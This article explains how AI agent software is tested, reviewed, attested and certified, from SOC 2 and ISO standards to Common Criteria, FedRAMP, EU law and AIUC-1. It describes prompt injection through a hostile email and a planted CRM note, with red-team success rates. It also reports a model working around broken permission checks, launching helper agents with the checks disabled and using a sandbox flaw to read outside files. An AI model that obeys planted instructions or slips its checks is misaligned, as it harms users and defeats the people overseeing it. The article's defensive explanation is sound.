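# Security certification and external review of AI agent software

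## How do internal testing, independent review and certification differ?

In AI agent software, a language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) can also read data and use tools to take actions such as sending an email, changing a file or filling in a web form. Companies sell agents that write code, sort inboxes, keep sales records and operate a web browser. These agents act with their user's access to accounts and documents, so a successful attack can do real damage, and organisations that buy them increasingly ask the seller whether they are "certified". People use that word loosely, and a buyer can conclude quite different things depending on whether the seller means tests by its own staff, a few weeks' work by hired specialists, an accountant's signed opinion or a formal decision by a certification body.

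### The parts of an agent and how each can fail

The model gets most of the attention. It takes in text, and often screenshots, and produces text, some of which is a request to use a tool. Its weakness is that it receives instructions and data in one stream, and nothing guarantees that it will keep them apart. A product's name also doesn't always tell users which model is running. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, automatically answers instead when a filter detects risky cybersecurity content. (A system card is the test report that a developer publishes with a new model.)

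The harness is the ordinary program code around the model that builds the prompts, runs the tools and enforces the permissions. It can fail as other code does, for example when a check does not run or when the sandbox, the closed-off environment meant to contain the agent, has a hole. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic caught rare cases of its model working around broken permission checks, and very rare cases of it launching helper agents with the checks disabled. These made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, a reassuringly low rate, but they show that the checks did not always run.

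An agent's tools limit what it can do. A tool can have flaws of its own, such as accepting a file path that it should refuse. Permissions determine how much the agent may do with its tools before a person has to agree. The most common mistake is to grant more permissions than the agent needs, such as letting an agent that only summarises mail also send it. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that any agent that can both read private data and act for the user is vulnerable.

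Memory consists of notes that the software saves from one session and adds to the prompts of later ones. If an attacker gets a sentence into memory, it can reappear long after the web page it came from is gone. Outside connections are the web pages, mailboxes, databases and other companies' services from which the agent draws its material. In a post on browser agents, Anthropic calls the exposed surface vast because any page, embedded document, advertisement or script may carry hostile instructions. Penligent, a software vendor, lists what may go into a working agent's prompt, including memory, tool definitions, descriptions of connected services and retrieved documents, with the user's request at the bottom. An attacker can plant instructions in anything on that list that outsiders can write to.

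### Prompt injection

Attackers can use this way in for prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent reads to make it follow their instructions. For example, an attacker might send an email with hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. When the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text along with everything else and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as though the user had asked it to. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without picking a victim.

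This example involves no conventional bug. The mail system delivered mail, the harness ran a tool that the permissions allowed, and the user was entitled to forward those messages. An assessor who examined only the ordinary code could find nothing wrong.

Telling the model to ignore planted instructions does not reliably work. Reco, a security vendor, planted a fake routing note in a customer record and had a sales agent running on a Fable model process the record. The agent had standing instructions to treat such fields as passive data, but it followed the note and looked up another company's deals. This is one success reported by one vendor, so it doesn't establish how often such attacks work, but it shows that a rule in the prompt does not enforce permissions.

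### Five kinds of assurance

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard that defines the field's terms, classifies assessments by who performs them. The provider of a product performs a first-party assessment, and a customer or someone else with a user's interest in the product performs a second-party one. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. A consultant who is not the provider's employee but works on its behalf and under its control still counts as first-party. ISO/IEC confirmed the standard in 2025, so these definitions are current.

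Internal testing is security testing by the organisation that builds or runs the software. That organisation also pays for the work and chooses the criteria, which may be just a list of attacks it worries about. The result is a test record that outsiders usually never see, or sometimes a published system card. A reader can conclude from it that the developer reports a particular success rate for particular attacks on a particular version. A developer's formal statement that its product meets a standard is a "declaration" in ISO/IEC terms, not a certification.

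In an independent security review, outside specialists examine the software for a limited time and write a report of findings, which are weaknesses recorded with their severity and evidence. The developer usually pays, though occasionally a large customer does. The two sides agree beforehand on what to examine, but the reviewers use skill and judgement, rather than a published list, to decide what to look for. There is no pass mark. The closest ISO/IEC term is probably "inspection", which a contract may limit to examination, with no verdict on conformity. Readers can take the report as evidence that the reviewers found these weaknesses in this version in the time they had, but not that the software has no others.

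Attestation has two meanings. ISO/IEC uses the word for any formal statement, following a decision, that something has met its requirements, so certification is one kind of attestation. Accountants use it more narrowly, for a signed professional opinion on whether a description or a set of controls holds, as in the SOC 2 reports that software companies show their customers. The narrower sense is more useful for sorting what sellers offer. The company under examination normally hires the accountant and also helps set the criteria. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* quotes Danielle Supkis Cheek of the audit software company Caseware, who describes a "scope negotiation" in which the vendor first considers its own risks and what it is trying to guard against, then chooses criteria on that basis. She also avoids the word "assurance" in some places, because it is often a regulated term,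 and calls the product an "evaluation report". A reader may conclude that a named firm, under professional rules, judged the description fair or the controls sound by the criteria printed in the report.

Certification is a third party's formal decision that a named object meets a published standard for a stated period. The applicant pays the certification body. ISO/IEC divides the process into gathering evidence, reviewing whether it suffices, deciding whether to grant or refuse certification and, if it is granted, issuing a statement of conformity. A reader of the certificate can conclude that the certifier found that the object met the standard, within the scope and dates printed on it. The object can be a product, a service, a person or an organisation's management system. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) notes that people most often associate certification with management system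 standards. A certificate for how a company manages its security work does not certify the agent itself. According to ISO/IEC, a statement of conformity is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

In accreditation, an authority examines a certifier or other assessor and recognises that it is competent, impartial and consistent in particular kinds of work. The assessor pays for the examination and receives an accreditation certificate listing the activities covered. The certificate is a reason to trust the certifier somewhat more for those activities, but it is not evidence about the agent. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), long the worldwide association of accreditation bodies, ceased operations on 1 January 2026, and its archived site now sends visitors to Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated. Older certificates may still carry the IAF name.

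### Internal testing in practice

The Fable 5.1 card, dated 1 September 2026, shows how a developer can test its own product. Anthropic built 110 browser environments and kept them out of training. Each contained an injection attack that professional red teamers, who attack systems to test them, had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic then ran newer models in these environments using the harness of Claude Cowork, one of its agent products, with ten attempts per environment. A program checked whether each injection succeeded.

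With the protections against prompt injection switched off, 29 of the 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded (2.64%), spread over ten environments. With "auto mode" on, none did. In auto mode, probes check tool results for anything that looks like a planted instruction, and a classifier blocks dangerous tool calls. Cowork customers do not get the unprotected configuration. Anthropic created it to measure how much of the safety came from the model and how much from the safeguards, a kind of test that only someone with full access can run.

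Zero is a good result against those attacks, but they came from work on an older model. For a harsher test in the same card, the security firm Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then let it attack each of them 200 times. The attacker's newest version succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on Fable 5.1 without probes and 12.80% with them. Even with probes, it succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers the test highly permissive, since real attackers usually cannot practise on the target and repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. That seems fair, but a buyer who had seen only the browser result would have badly misjudged the coding agent's security.

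In the run without probes, every successful attack came through a response from the fallback model, Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests answered by the new model, Fable 5.1, led to a successful attack. Someone who counted only Fable 5.1's answers would have reported no successful attacks, even though the model and its fallback together failed in more than half of the attempts.

Results for other models vary just as widely with the test set-up. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, working through a graphical interface. A single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The Decoder wrote that Claude Opus 5 was nearly immune to prompt injection in Anthropic's own software because no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios.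 Gray Swan's stronger coding attacker later succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts on that model without probes and 18.21% with them. Both sets of Opus 5 results are correct, but they come from tests of different things, and the developer chooses what to test.

### What each does better

The case for internal testing rests on full access and speed. A developer can run its tests on every build, which hardly any outside assessor could keep up. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, with a new round of prompt injection tests, three weeks after the Fable 5.1 card. The company released Fable 5.1's successor on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

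Outside reviewers are better at finding problems that nobody inside thought to test for. Anthropic ran most of the Fable 5.1 evaluations in-house, but it acknowledges that outside evaluators, rather than its internal evaluations, caught several recent incidents. In one, a partner noticed the model using a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside the sandbox, then found that the previous model, Fable 5, had used the same flaw. Anthropic rates the incident as low severity. Testing a model is not quite the same as reviewing a product's security, but outsiders have the same advantage in both. The partner brought its own environment and perspective, and it didn't need a checklist item to notice the problem.

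Neither of them gives a buyer an easy way to compare two products, and comparison is hard even with a shared benchmark. The benchmark Gray Swan made with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers contains 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% of the time against the most robust model from any other developer. However, the models may not have had the same protection. The Claude models ran with their general blocking filters on and their injection safeguards off, while Anthropic understands that the others ran through public access points that may or may not include extra protection. Scores published at different times may not be comparable either. The Decoder had given Opus 5's score on this benchmark as 2.0%, and the September card gives it as 4.8%, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios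 and 670 attacks to its report and included the fallback behaviour.

Certification holds every applicant to the same published standard. Someone outside the company must sign the decision to grant or refuse a certificate, and the certifier can later suspend or withdraw it. However, a standard covers only what its writers anticipated, which is a serious limitation when attacks change from month to month. An accountant's attestation falls between independent review and certification, because the professional rules for the work are strict but there is more freedom in choosing the criteria.

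### Certification and formal verification

Formal verification is different from certification. It is mathematical proof that a piece of code meets a precise specification, usually with a computer program checking every step. An engineer might prove, for example, that the harness never runs a tool unless the permission check has returned "allow". The proof's validity does not depend on who wrote it or who paid for it, and it covers only the property in the specification, which may not be the property a buyer cares about. A proof does not need a certifier, though a certifier may accept one as evidence. Most certificates involve no proof. The terms are easy to confuse because ISO/IEC uses plain "verification" to mean confirming through objective evidence that a claim is true, which requires no mathematics, and computer scientists sometimes call a machine-checkable proof a "certificate". A buyer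 who is told that an agent is "formally verified" needs the specification to know what was proved.

| Kind | Who does the work; who usually pays | Criteria | Document | What a reader may believe | Does best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | The developer or operator; the same | Its own choice | Test record or system card | By the developer's account, these attacks on this version succeeded this often | Full access; can run on every build |
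| Independent security review | Outside specialists; usually the developer | Agreed scope, then expert judgement | Report of findings, no pass mark | These specialists found these weaknesses in the time they had | Finds problems on nobody's list |
| Attestation | Accountant or assessor; the company under examination | Stated criteria, partly the company's choice | Signed opinion | A named firm judged the description or controls sound by those criteria | Professional rules and a signature |
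| Certification | Certification body; the applicant | Published standard | Certificate with scope and dates | The certifier decided that this object met this standard | Comparable criteria and a formal decision |
| Accreditation | Accreditation authority; the certifier or assessor | Competence, impartiality, consistency | Accreditation certificate with a list of activities | This assessor is competent for these activities | Checks the checker |

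## What do general security certificates say about an agent?

When customers ask for certification, the seller of an agent usually offers a document from one of a few general schemes. SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates cover how a company looks after its systems and data, and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates cover how it manages AI. Common Criteria, which grew out of government purchasing, covers individual products, and FedRAMP covers cloud services for US federal agencies.

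None of these schemes unconditionally requires anyone to try the hostile email attack from the previous section on a mail agent before the seller gets its certificate. Most require the test only if the seller has named the attack as a risk or promised protection against it.

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Criteria | Who decides | Must anyone test the hostile email? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
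| SOC 2 | One system, as the company describes it, and the controls around it | AICPA's Trust Services Criteria | An accounting firm, in a signed opinion | No, unless the company lists such a test as a control |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | How an organisation manages information security | The standard, plus the controls the organisation selects | A certification body | No, unless the organisation's own risk assessment leads there |
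| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | The standard, plus the controls the organisation selects | A certification body | No; the organisation decides how to test its AI |
| Common Criteria, EUCC | A named product version in a named configuration | The developer's security target | A certification body, using a laboratory's report | Only if a claim in the security target covers it |
| FedRAMP | A cloud service inside a stated boundary | Controls from a NIST catalogue | The FedRAMP programme and the agency that uses the service | No, though testers may include it in a penetration test |

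### SOC 2

SOC 2 belongs to the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body of US accountants. A licensed, independent accountant examines a company's controls, the measures it says it runs, such as a quarterly check of who can access customer data. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists five categories of criteria: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security, which has 33 of the 61 current criteria, is compulsory. *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (Fitzgerald, 2026) explains that a company adds the other categories according to what it has promised its customers, so two SOC 2 reports may cover different categories.

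The reports come in two types. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) is a Type I report, which covers whether security controls were suitably designed as of a single day, here 1 August 2025. For this report, an accountant examined the platform on which METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, runs its evaluations. Fragment's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025), on the company's ledger software, is a Type II report, which also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period, here 10 February to 10 May 2025.

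Type II is better evidence because the accountant must examine what people did over those months. The accountant might check a sample of code changes to confirm that a second engineer approved each one. But people can carry out a control perfectly and still miss the problem. If the control is a quarterly review of the agent's permissions, the accountant looks for records of the reviews and will rarely question a manager's decision to let the agent write to strangers.

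#### The system description

The company writes the description of the system under examination, and the accountant gives an opinion on whether that description is fair. AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2023) can be applied to an entire organisation or only to part of it, such as a subsidiary or division. A software company may therefore show buyers of its new agent a valid SOC 2 report that covers only its older document storage product. Buyers can check whether the description names the agent and includes its tools, its memory and the model behind it. If the description mentions only servers, databases and staff, the accountant had no reason to examine the agent.

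Buyers will usually have to ask for a SOC 2 report, because companies restrict who may read it. The badge on a seller's website doesn't show what the report's system description covers.

#### The model provider as a subcontractor

Many agents depend on a model that another company runs. Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* says a SOC 2 report must account for any vendor that performs controls the seller relies on to keep its commitments. The AICPA calls such a vendor a "subservice organization". The report can either leave out the vendor's own controls (the carve-out method) or include them (the inclusive method), according to Scytale, a compliance software company.

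With a carve-out, the seller's accountant does not test what happens at the model provider. The seller states which controls it assumes are in place at the provider and at its own customers. In a typical statement, the management of Windsor Group AG (2026) asserts that the company's controls operated effectively from 20 February to 20 May 2026 and gave reasonable assurance that it met its commitments, *if* the controls it assumed at its subcontractors and customers also operated effectively.

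That condition matters a great deal for an agent, because the customer may decide whether the agent can send mail without approval. The seller can list a sensible choice among its assumptions, and the accountant could then give a clean opinion even if a customer runs the same agent with every safeguard off. The inclusive method wouldn't help much with the email either, because it would cover the provider's controls over access, staff and changes but not how the model reacts to planted instructions.

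#### The hostile email under SOC 2

AICPA attaches "points of focus" to each criterion, characteristics an accountant may consider when judging whether the company meets it. The 2022 update added and revised some of these but left the criteria unchanged, as Colby (2023) notes in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*. The points of focus include penetration testing, in which hired testers attack a system as an intruder would, as one example of how management can check its own controls. A company does not have to address every point of focus. According to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, the test is whether the company's controls materially meet the criteria.

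AICPA has not issued binding rules on AI that would fill the gap either. *What Does the AICPA Require of Artificial Intelligence?* (2023), by the audit firm Schellman, cites no authoritative AICPA guidance on AI, even after an update in April 2026. Schellman would examine an AI application much as it examines other systems, starting with shared features such as logins, access rights and infrastructure. It would also seek to understand the application's design and data handling thoroughly. An accountant who works this way could well ask about prompt injection, but is not required to test for it.

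The accountant's review does cover prompt injection by email if the company lists a control such as "we test every release for prompt injection". The accountant would then ask for the test records and check that someone ran the tests and dealt with the failures. This check is useful, but the company still chose the attacks, and the accountant would normally not repeat them.

The quality of the firm matters because so much depends on the accountant's judgement. In Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, accountants who perform these examinations warn that a push for high volume may reduce quality and objectivity. They have a financial interest in saying so, since cheaper competitors threaten their fees. Still, a hurried examiner is unlikely to ask about an attack that the criteria don't mention.

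### ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers an information security management system, the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and corrections an organisation uses to manage its security. The organisation decides which sites, teams and services the system covers. It assesses its own risks, chooses how to treat them and checks its choices against a reference list of 93 controls in the current (2022) edition. It then writes a "statement of applicability" that names the controls it uses and gives a reason for each one it leaves out.

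Auditors from a certification body read these documents, interview staff and sample records. Someone at the certification body who did not take part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate. The audit is a serious check of matters that affect an agent's customers, such as whether former employees still have passwords. However, the auditors are examining the organisation, and they may finish without ever opening the agent.

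Several of the 93 controls could apply to the hostile email, including one on preventing data leaks, one on security testing during development, and others on managing suppliers. Whether any of them is applied to this kind of attack depends on the seller's risk assessment. If the seller has recorded prompt injection as a risk, the auditors can ask how it treated that risk and whether the treatment works. If it hasn't, an auditor who knows agents may object that the assessment is incomplete, but one who doesn't may well miss the omission. A buyer can check this by asking for the statement of applicability and the risk register's entry on prompt injection. Sellers often refuse to share the register, but they can at least say whether the entry exists.

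ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, follows the same pattern for AI. An organisation must consider how its AI systems could affect individuals and society as well as itself. The standard's reference list of 38 controls covers data, documentation, suppliers and the life of a system from design to operation. The standard applies to organisations that use AI as well as those that build it, so a certificate may cover only how a company's staff use other firms' chatbots, and not the agent the company sells.

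This standard is slightly more relevant to the email than ISO/IEC 27001, because one of its controls calls for the organisation to define and document how it verifies and validates its AI systems. But the organisation chooses the measures, so it could test thoroughly for accuracy and unfair treatment of applicants and meet the control without running any attacks. The standard also covers many concerns besides security, and an auditor with a few days on site has to divide the time among them.

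Neither standard sets a minimum test for an agent, so holding both certificates doesn't mean an agent has passed one. Buyers sometimes wrongly assume that a security certificate and an AI certificate together cover the security of AI.

### Common Criteria

Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is the scheme in this group that certifies a product. A licensed laboratory examines and attacks the product, then a certification body, often part of a national cybersecurity agency, checks the laboratory's work and decides whether to certify the product. In principle, this scheme could answer the question about the email better than the others, but whether it does depends on a few documents that the developer writes before the evaluation starts.

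#### Target, claims and configuration

The "target of evaluation" is exactly what the laboratory examines, specified down to the version number. It can be much smaller than the product on sale. The developer of the mail agent might define it as version 4.2 of the harness and put the model, the mail server and the cloud platform in the "operational environment". The laboratory then takes the environment as given and does not evaluate it.

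The "security target" is the document that contains the claims. It lists the threats the product is meant to counter, the assumptions about its surroundings and the security functions it must perform, most of which the developer picks from a standard catalogue. It also specifies how much evidence the laboratory will examine. The evaluators check that the document is consistent, for example that each listed threat is addressed by a function or an assumption, but they do not add threats that the developer left out.

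Groups of buyers, governments and manufacturers limit developers' freedom to choose their own security claims by writing "protection profiles", ready-made sets of threats and requirements for a type of product. The US scheme accepts only products that follow an approved profile, while other countries also accept a security target that the developer wrote freely. The established profiles describe products such as smartcards, firewalls and operating systems, so an agent's developer will probably have to write most of the claims itself.

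A certificate covers only the "evaluated configuration", the set-up in which the laboratory tested the product. Suppose the developer submits the mail agent with sending restricted to addresses inside the customer's company. If a customer switches on outside mail, perhaps with a single click, the certificate no longer covers their set-up. The guidance that comes with a certified product describes how to install it in the evaluated configuration, which is often stricter than the default.

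#### The email in an evaluation

Suppose a vendor claims in its security target that the harness runs a tool only when the user's permissions allow it. The laboratory tests this claim, finds no way around the check and passes the product. A hostile email can still get the agent to forward the user's messages, because the user is allowed to forward them. The customer can therefore lose data even though the certificate is correct.

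The developer could make a better claim, such as that the agent never sends anything to a new outside address until the user has confirmed the address in a separate window. Ordinary code can enforce that. The scheme would then require the evaluators to test the claim by trying to get data out without a confirmation, including by the obvious method of sending the agent a hostile email.

A claim that the model itself ignores planted instructions would be much harder to certify. Evaluators rate an attack by what the attacker needs, such as time, expertise, knowledge of the product and special equipment. The product fails if any attack within the agreed range works. In Anthropic's browser tests, about one attempt in forty succeeded against Fable 5.1 without its safeguards. An attacker can resend an email with almost no effort, so an evaluator would probably treat this as a working attack that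 needs very little skill. A sensible developer would leave the claim out, or add an assumption that all incoming mail comes from trusted senders. That assumption would make the certificate close to useless for a mail agent, and a reader who skipped the assumptions wouldn't notice.

In a well-known precedent, Microsoft obtained a Common Criteria certificate for Windows 2000 in 2002, at level 4 of the scale described below. The protection profile assumed a well-managed community of non-hostile users and aimed to protect against casual or accidental breaches. People still connected Windows 2000 to the internet, where those assumptions did not hold.

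#### Assurance levels

The seven "evaluation assurance levels", EAL1 to EAL7, are standard packages of evidence. Each includes what the lower ones require.

| Level | Official name | Evidence that the level adds, in brief | Attacker whom the evaluators imitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Description of the interfaces, user guidance | Basic |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Outline of the design, the developer's test records | Basic |
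| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Deeper tests, security of the development site | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Source code, detailed design | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | Design in a structured notation | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | Mathematical model of the security policy | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Mathematical specification and high-level design | High |

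At higher levels, evaluators see more of the product's insides and, from EAL4 upwards, imitate stronger attackers, but they do this only to check the claims in the security target. The level is therefore not a score for how secure the product is, although people often read it that way. Raising the mail agent from EAL2 to EAL5 would give a buyer much better grounds to believe that the permission check works, but it would not add the model to the target of evaluation or the hostile email to the list of threats.

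A product with an EAL2 certificate and broad claims may protect a customer better than one with an EAL5 certificate and a single narrow claim. Buyers can interpret the level only alongside the security target, which certification bodies normally publish. Reading the threats and assumptions it lists takes less time than most buyers expect.

#### EUCC

EUCC is the European Union's certification scheme based on Common Criteria. The European Commission set it up in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482, which has applied since 27 February 2025, and it is replacing the EU's separate national schemes. It keeps the security target, the target of evaluation and the evaluated configuration. The main difference for a reader is that EUCC certificates are labelled with one of two assurance levels, "substantial" or "high".

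The label depends on how deeply the laboratory searched for weaknesses, which Common Criteria grades from 1 to 5. Grades 1 and 2 count as "substantial" and grades 3 to 5 as "high". As with the EAL scale, a "high" certificate for a mail agent's harness would mean only that capable attackers failed to break the stated claims, whatever those were. EUCC is voluntary unless another law makes it compulsory, and it has no requirements specific to agents.

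### FedRAMP authorisation

FedRAMP is the US government's programme for deciding which cloud services federal agencies may use. It assesses a cloud service inside an "authorisation boundary", a line on a diagram that shows which components and connections count as part of the service. The traditional route uses security controls from SP 800-53, a large catalogue published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as its criteria. There are sets of controls for low, moderate and high impact, and the moderate set contains more than 300.

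The provider documents how it meets each control, and an independent assessor tests the controls, scans the system for known flaws and runs a penetration test. The FedRAMP programme reviews the package of documents and test results. An official at the agency that wants the service then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. That decision concerns one agency's use, so a private buyer with different data and permissions may need to decide differently.

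FedRAMP's boundary gives it an advantage over a SOC 2 carve-out. If an agent sends federal data to a model provider, the provider generally has to be inside the boundary or hold its own authorisation, so the seller can't just assume the provider is secure. But the controls still concern how the provider protects and runs its systems, and a well-protected model can still follow malicious instructions in an email.

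FedRAMP's penetration testing guidance for the traditional route calls for a phishing campaign, in which testers send deceptive emails to the provider's own staff and record who falls for them. The guidance does not prescribe the same test for an agent that reads email. Good testers may try it, since the agent is part of the service under attack, and a buyer can check the test plan to see whether they did.

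FedRAMP now has a "Class A" certification tier, and Schellman wrote in June 2026 that it was built specifically for companies that already have a SOC 2 Type II report. The tier spares small companies a long and expensive project, but a government buyer who sees a Class A listing may be relying largely on a SOC 2 examination, which has the gaps for agents described above.

### Agent-specific criteria in 2026

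Standards bodies and lawmakers have begun to write criteria that cover agents. As of December 2026, AICPA had made the most concrete proposal for the general schemes.

#### AICPA's draft criteria

In October 2026 the AICPA published a draft of new Trust Services Criteria. According to Umesh, its new points of focus include prompt manipulation, data poisoning (planting harmful material in a model's training data), model monitoring and risks from automated decisions. Fitzgerald, who writes for the compliance software company Secureframe, reports that the draft cuts the criteria from 61 to 50 and that one analysis found language about AI in 17 of the 50. Fitzgerald also reports that prompt injection appears under criterion CC5.6, in the group on access controls, and that criterion CC8.1, on vendors, has a point of focus on evaluating outside components, including AI models, programming interfaces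 and plugins.

The second of these may matter as much as the first. Companies often track suppliers by contract, so they may miss a model that an engineer connects through an API without going through purchasing. Under the draft, the accountant would have clearer grounds to ask how the company identified and evaluated such a model. The company would still do the evaluation, and the accountant would not test the model.

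The draft would probably not require anyone to try the hostile email. Points of focus would remain guidance, and a company could satisfy its accountant with other controls, such as a rule that a person approves all outgoing mail. Fitzgerald also reports that guidance on applying the criteria to AI components is still in preparation. But an accountant could point to a line on prompt injection and ask what the company does about it, which would be awkward for a company that has an agent and no answer.

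AICPA is taking comments on the draft criteria until 15 January 2027. If approved, they would apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though companies could adopt them earlier. Schellman cautioned in November 2026 that the draft could still change. A Type II examination whose observation period starts during 2027 will most likely use the old criteria, so buyers will still be reading such reports in 2028 and should check which edition the accountant applied. AICPA is also revising the rules for the system description, as O'Bannon (2026) reports in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*. This revision could be just as useful for agents, since so much depends on what the company chooses to describe.

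AICPA has taken a faster route alongside SOC 2. According to Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, it has joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the firm behind the agent standard AIUC-1, in offering an examination of AI systems and agents.

#### NIST's overlays and agent standards

NIST does not certify products, but other bodies base their requirements on its documents. In August 2025 it proposed "control overlays" for AI systems. An overlay adapts the SP 800-53 catalogue to a technology by selecting controls, adding detail and explaining how to apply them. Two of the proposals cover agents, one for a single agent and one for several working together.

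FedRAMP draws on the same catalogue, so an overlay could turn a general control on information flow into a specific instruction, which assessors could test, about what an agent may do with text from outsiders. This would happen only where an agency or programme adopted the overlay. Until then, a seller who claims to "follow the NIST overlay" is making a declaration about its own product, and a buyer should ask which draft the seller used.

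NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also worked directly on agents, asking the public for information on their security in January 2026 and announcing an initiative on agent standards in February. Part of the work concerns identity and authorisation, meaning how a system can tell which agent is acting, for whom and with what rights. Good standards there would limit the damage from a hostile email, because an agent with narrow rights can leak less information. They would help less when the user is entitled to forward the messages.

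#### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act and AI Act

In EU product law, "conformity assessment" is the procedure by which a manufacturer shows that a product meets the legal requirements before selling it. For most software, the manufacturer carries out the assessment itself and signs a declaration, which is a first-party statement in ISO/IEC's terms.

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, applies to hardware and software products with a data connection. It would normally cover an agent that customers install on a computer. It may not cover a service that runs only in the cloud, unless such a product needs the service to work. The rules on outside assessment bodies have applied since 11 June 2026, and since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

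Those requirements come closer to covering the email than most of the certificates do. The manufacturer must assess the product's cybersecurity risks, limit the ways attackers can reach it, and test its security effectively and regularly. An honest risk assessment of a mail agent would presumably have to include prompt injection. However, the Act doesn't mention a prompt injection test, and no outsider checks the assessment of an ordinary product before it is sold.

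Products on the Act's "important" list, such as web browsers, face stricter rules. A browser's manufacturer must have an outside body assess it unless the manufacturer follows recognised standards or a suitable certification scheme. A browser with a built-in agent could fall into this group if browsing is its core function, while a mail agent that occasionally opens web pages probably would not.

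The cybersecurity requirement in the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies only to "high-risk" systems. These usually include an agent that screens job applicants but not an assistant that sorts mail. Developers must protect high-risk systems against outsiders who try to change their behaviour, including, where appropriate, through inputs designed to make the model err. This arguably covers the hostile email, though the Act does not use the term "prompt injection". For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring, the developer again assesses its own compliance.

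The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed moving it to as late as 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate. A seller that claims to comply with the AI Act should therefore say which duties it means and when they start to apply. If a high-risk system comes under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, and meets the latter's essential requirements, it also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration shows it. For an agent that screens job applicants, the only evidence on prompt injection may then be the manufacturer's own risk assessment and tests, kept in technical files that market authorities can demand but customers usually can't.

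## How does certification made for AI agents work?

A seller can hold a SOC 2 report and both ISO/IEC certificates even if nobody has ever sent its mail agent a hostile email. AIUC-1, a standard for individual agents, is meant to close that gap. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched it in 2025. An agent must go through adversarial testing, in which testers play the attacker, before it is certified and every three months afterward. AIUC also sells insurance against the harm that agents do, which is its best argument for the scheme and also the main reason to distrust it.

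AIUC-1 groups its requirements into six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Counts of the requirements differ. Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Has 51 Requirements. Here's Which Ones You Can Actually Automate* (2026) mentions that an update early in the year merged two of them. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 for the January 2026 edition. According to ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*, an unofficial wiki, AIUC publishes the individual requirements but no single official total. AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so a buyer learns more from which edition the auditor used than from how many requirements the agent met.

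### From application to certificate

The vendor first chooses which agent to certify. Companies with several agents typically begin with the riskiest, meaning those that decide most on their own, reach the most sensitive data or would do the most damage if they failed, according to *What is AIUC-1?* by Sigman (2026), who works for Schellman, the first firm to audit against the standard. This order doesn't seem to be required. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", as the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, so the vendor decides what counts as one. It has similar freedom over which tools, data flows and deployments to include. Sensiba, an accounting firm that also audits against AIUC-1, uses this stage to define the agent, review its architecture and agree on what evidence the vendor must supply. If a mail agent can write to outside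 addresses, for example, this is the stage at which someone should insist that the certification cover that ability.

Next the vendor hands over its policies, technical documents, safeguards and test procedures. According to Sigman, AIUC's staff look for gaps in this material and help the vendor fill them, which can mean rewriting a policy or changing the software. This is convenient for the vendor, but it means that AIUC helps prepare the agents it will later test and certify. ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for product certification bodies, forbids them from offering consultancy to their clients.

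Once the vendor has closed the gaps, AIUC attacks the agent to test for prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls, harmful output and hallucinations (confident false statements). Fieldguide (2026), which sells agents to audit firms and holds a certificate, describes thousands of test scenarios drawn from real incidents. KPMG (2026) reports more than 900 tests of its certified agent platform, aIQ Capture. The amount of testing behind a certificate may therefore vary considerably between agents.

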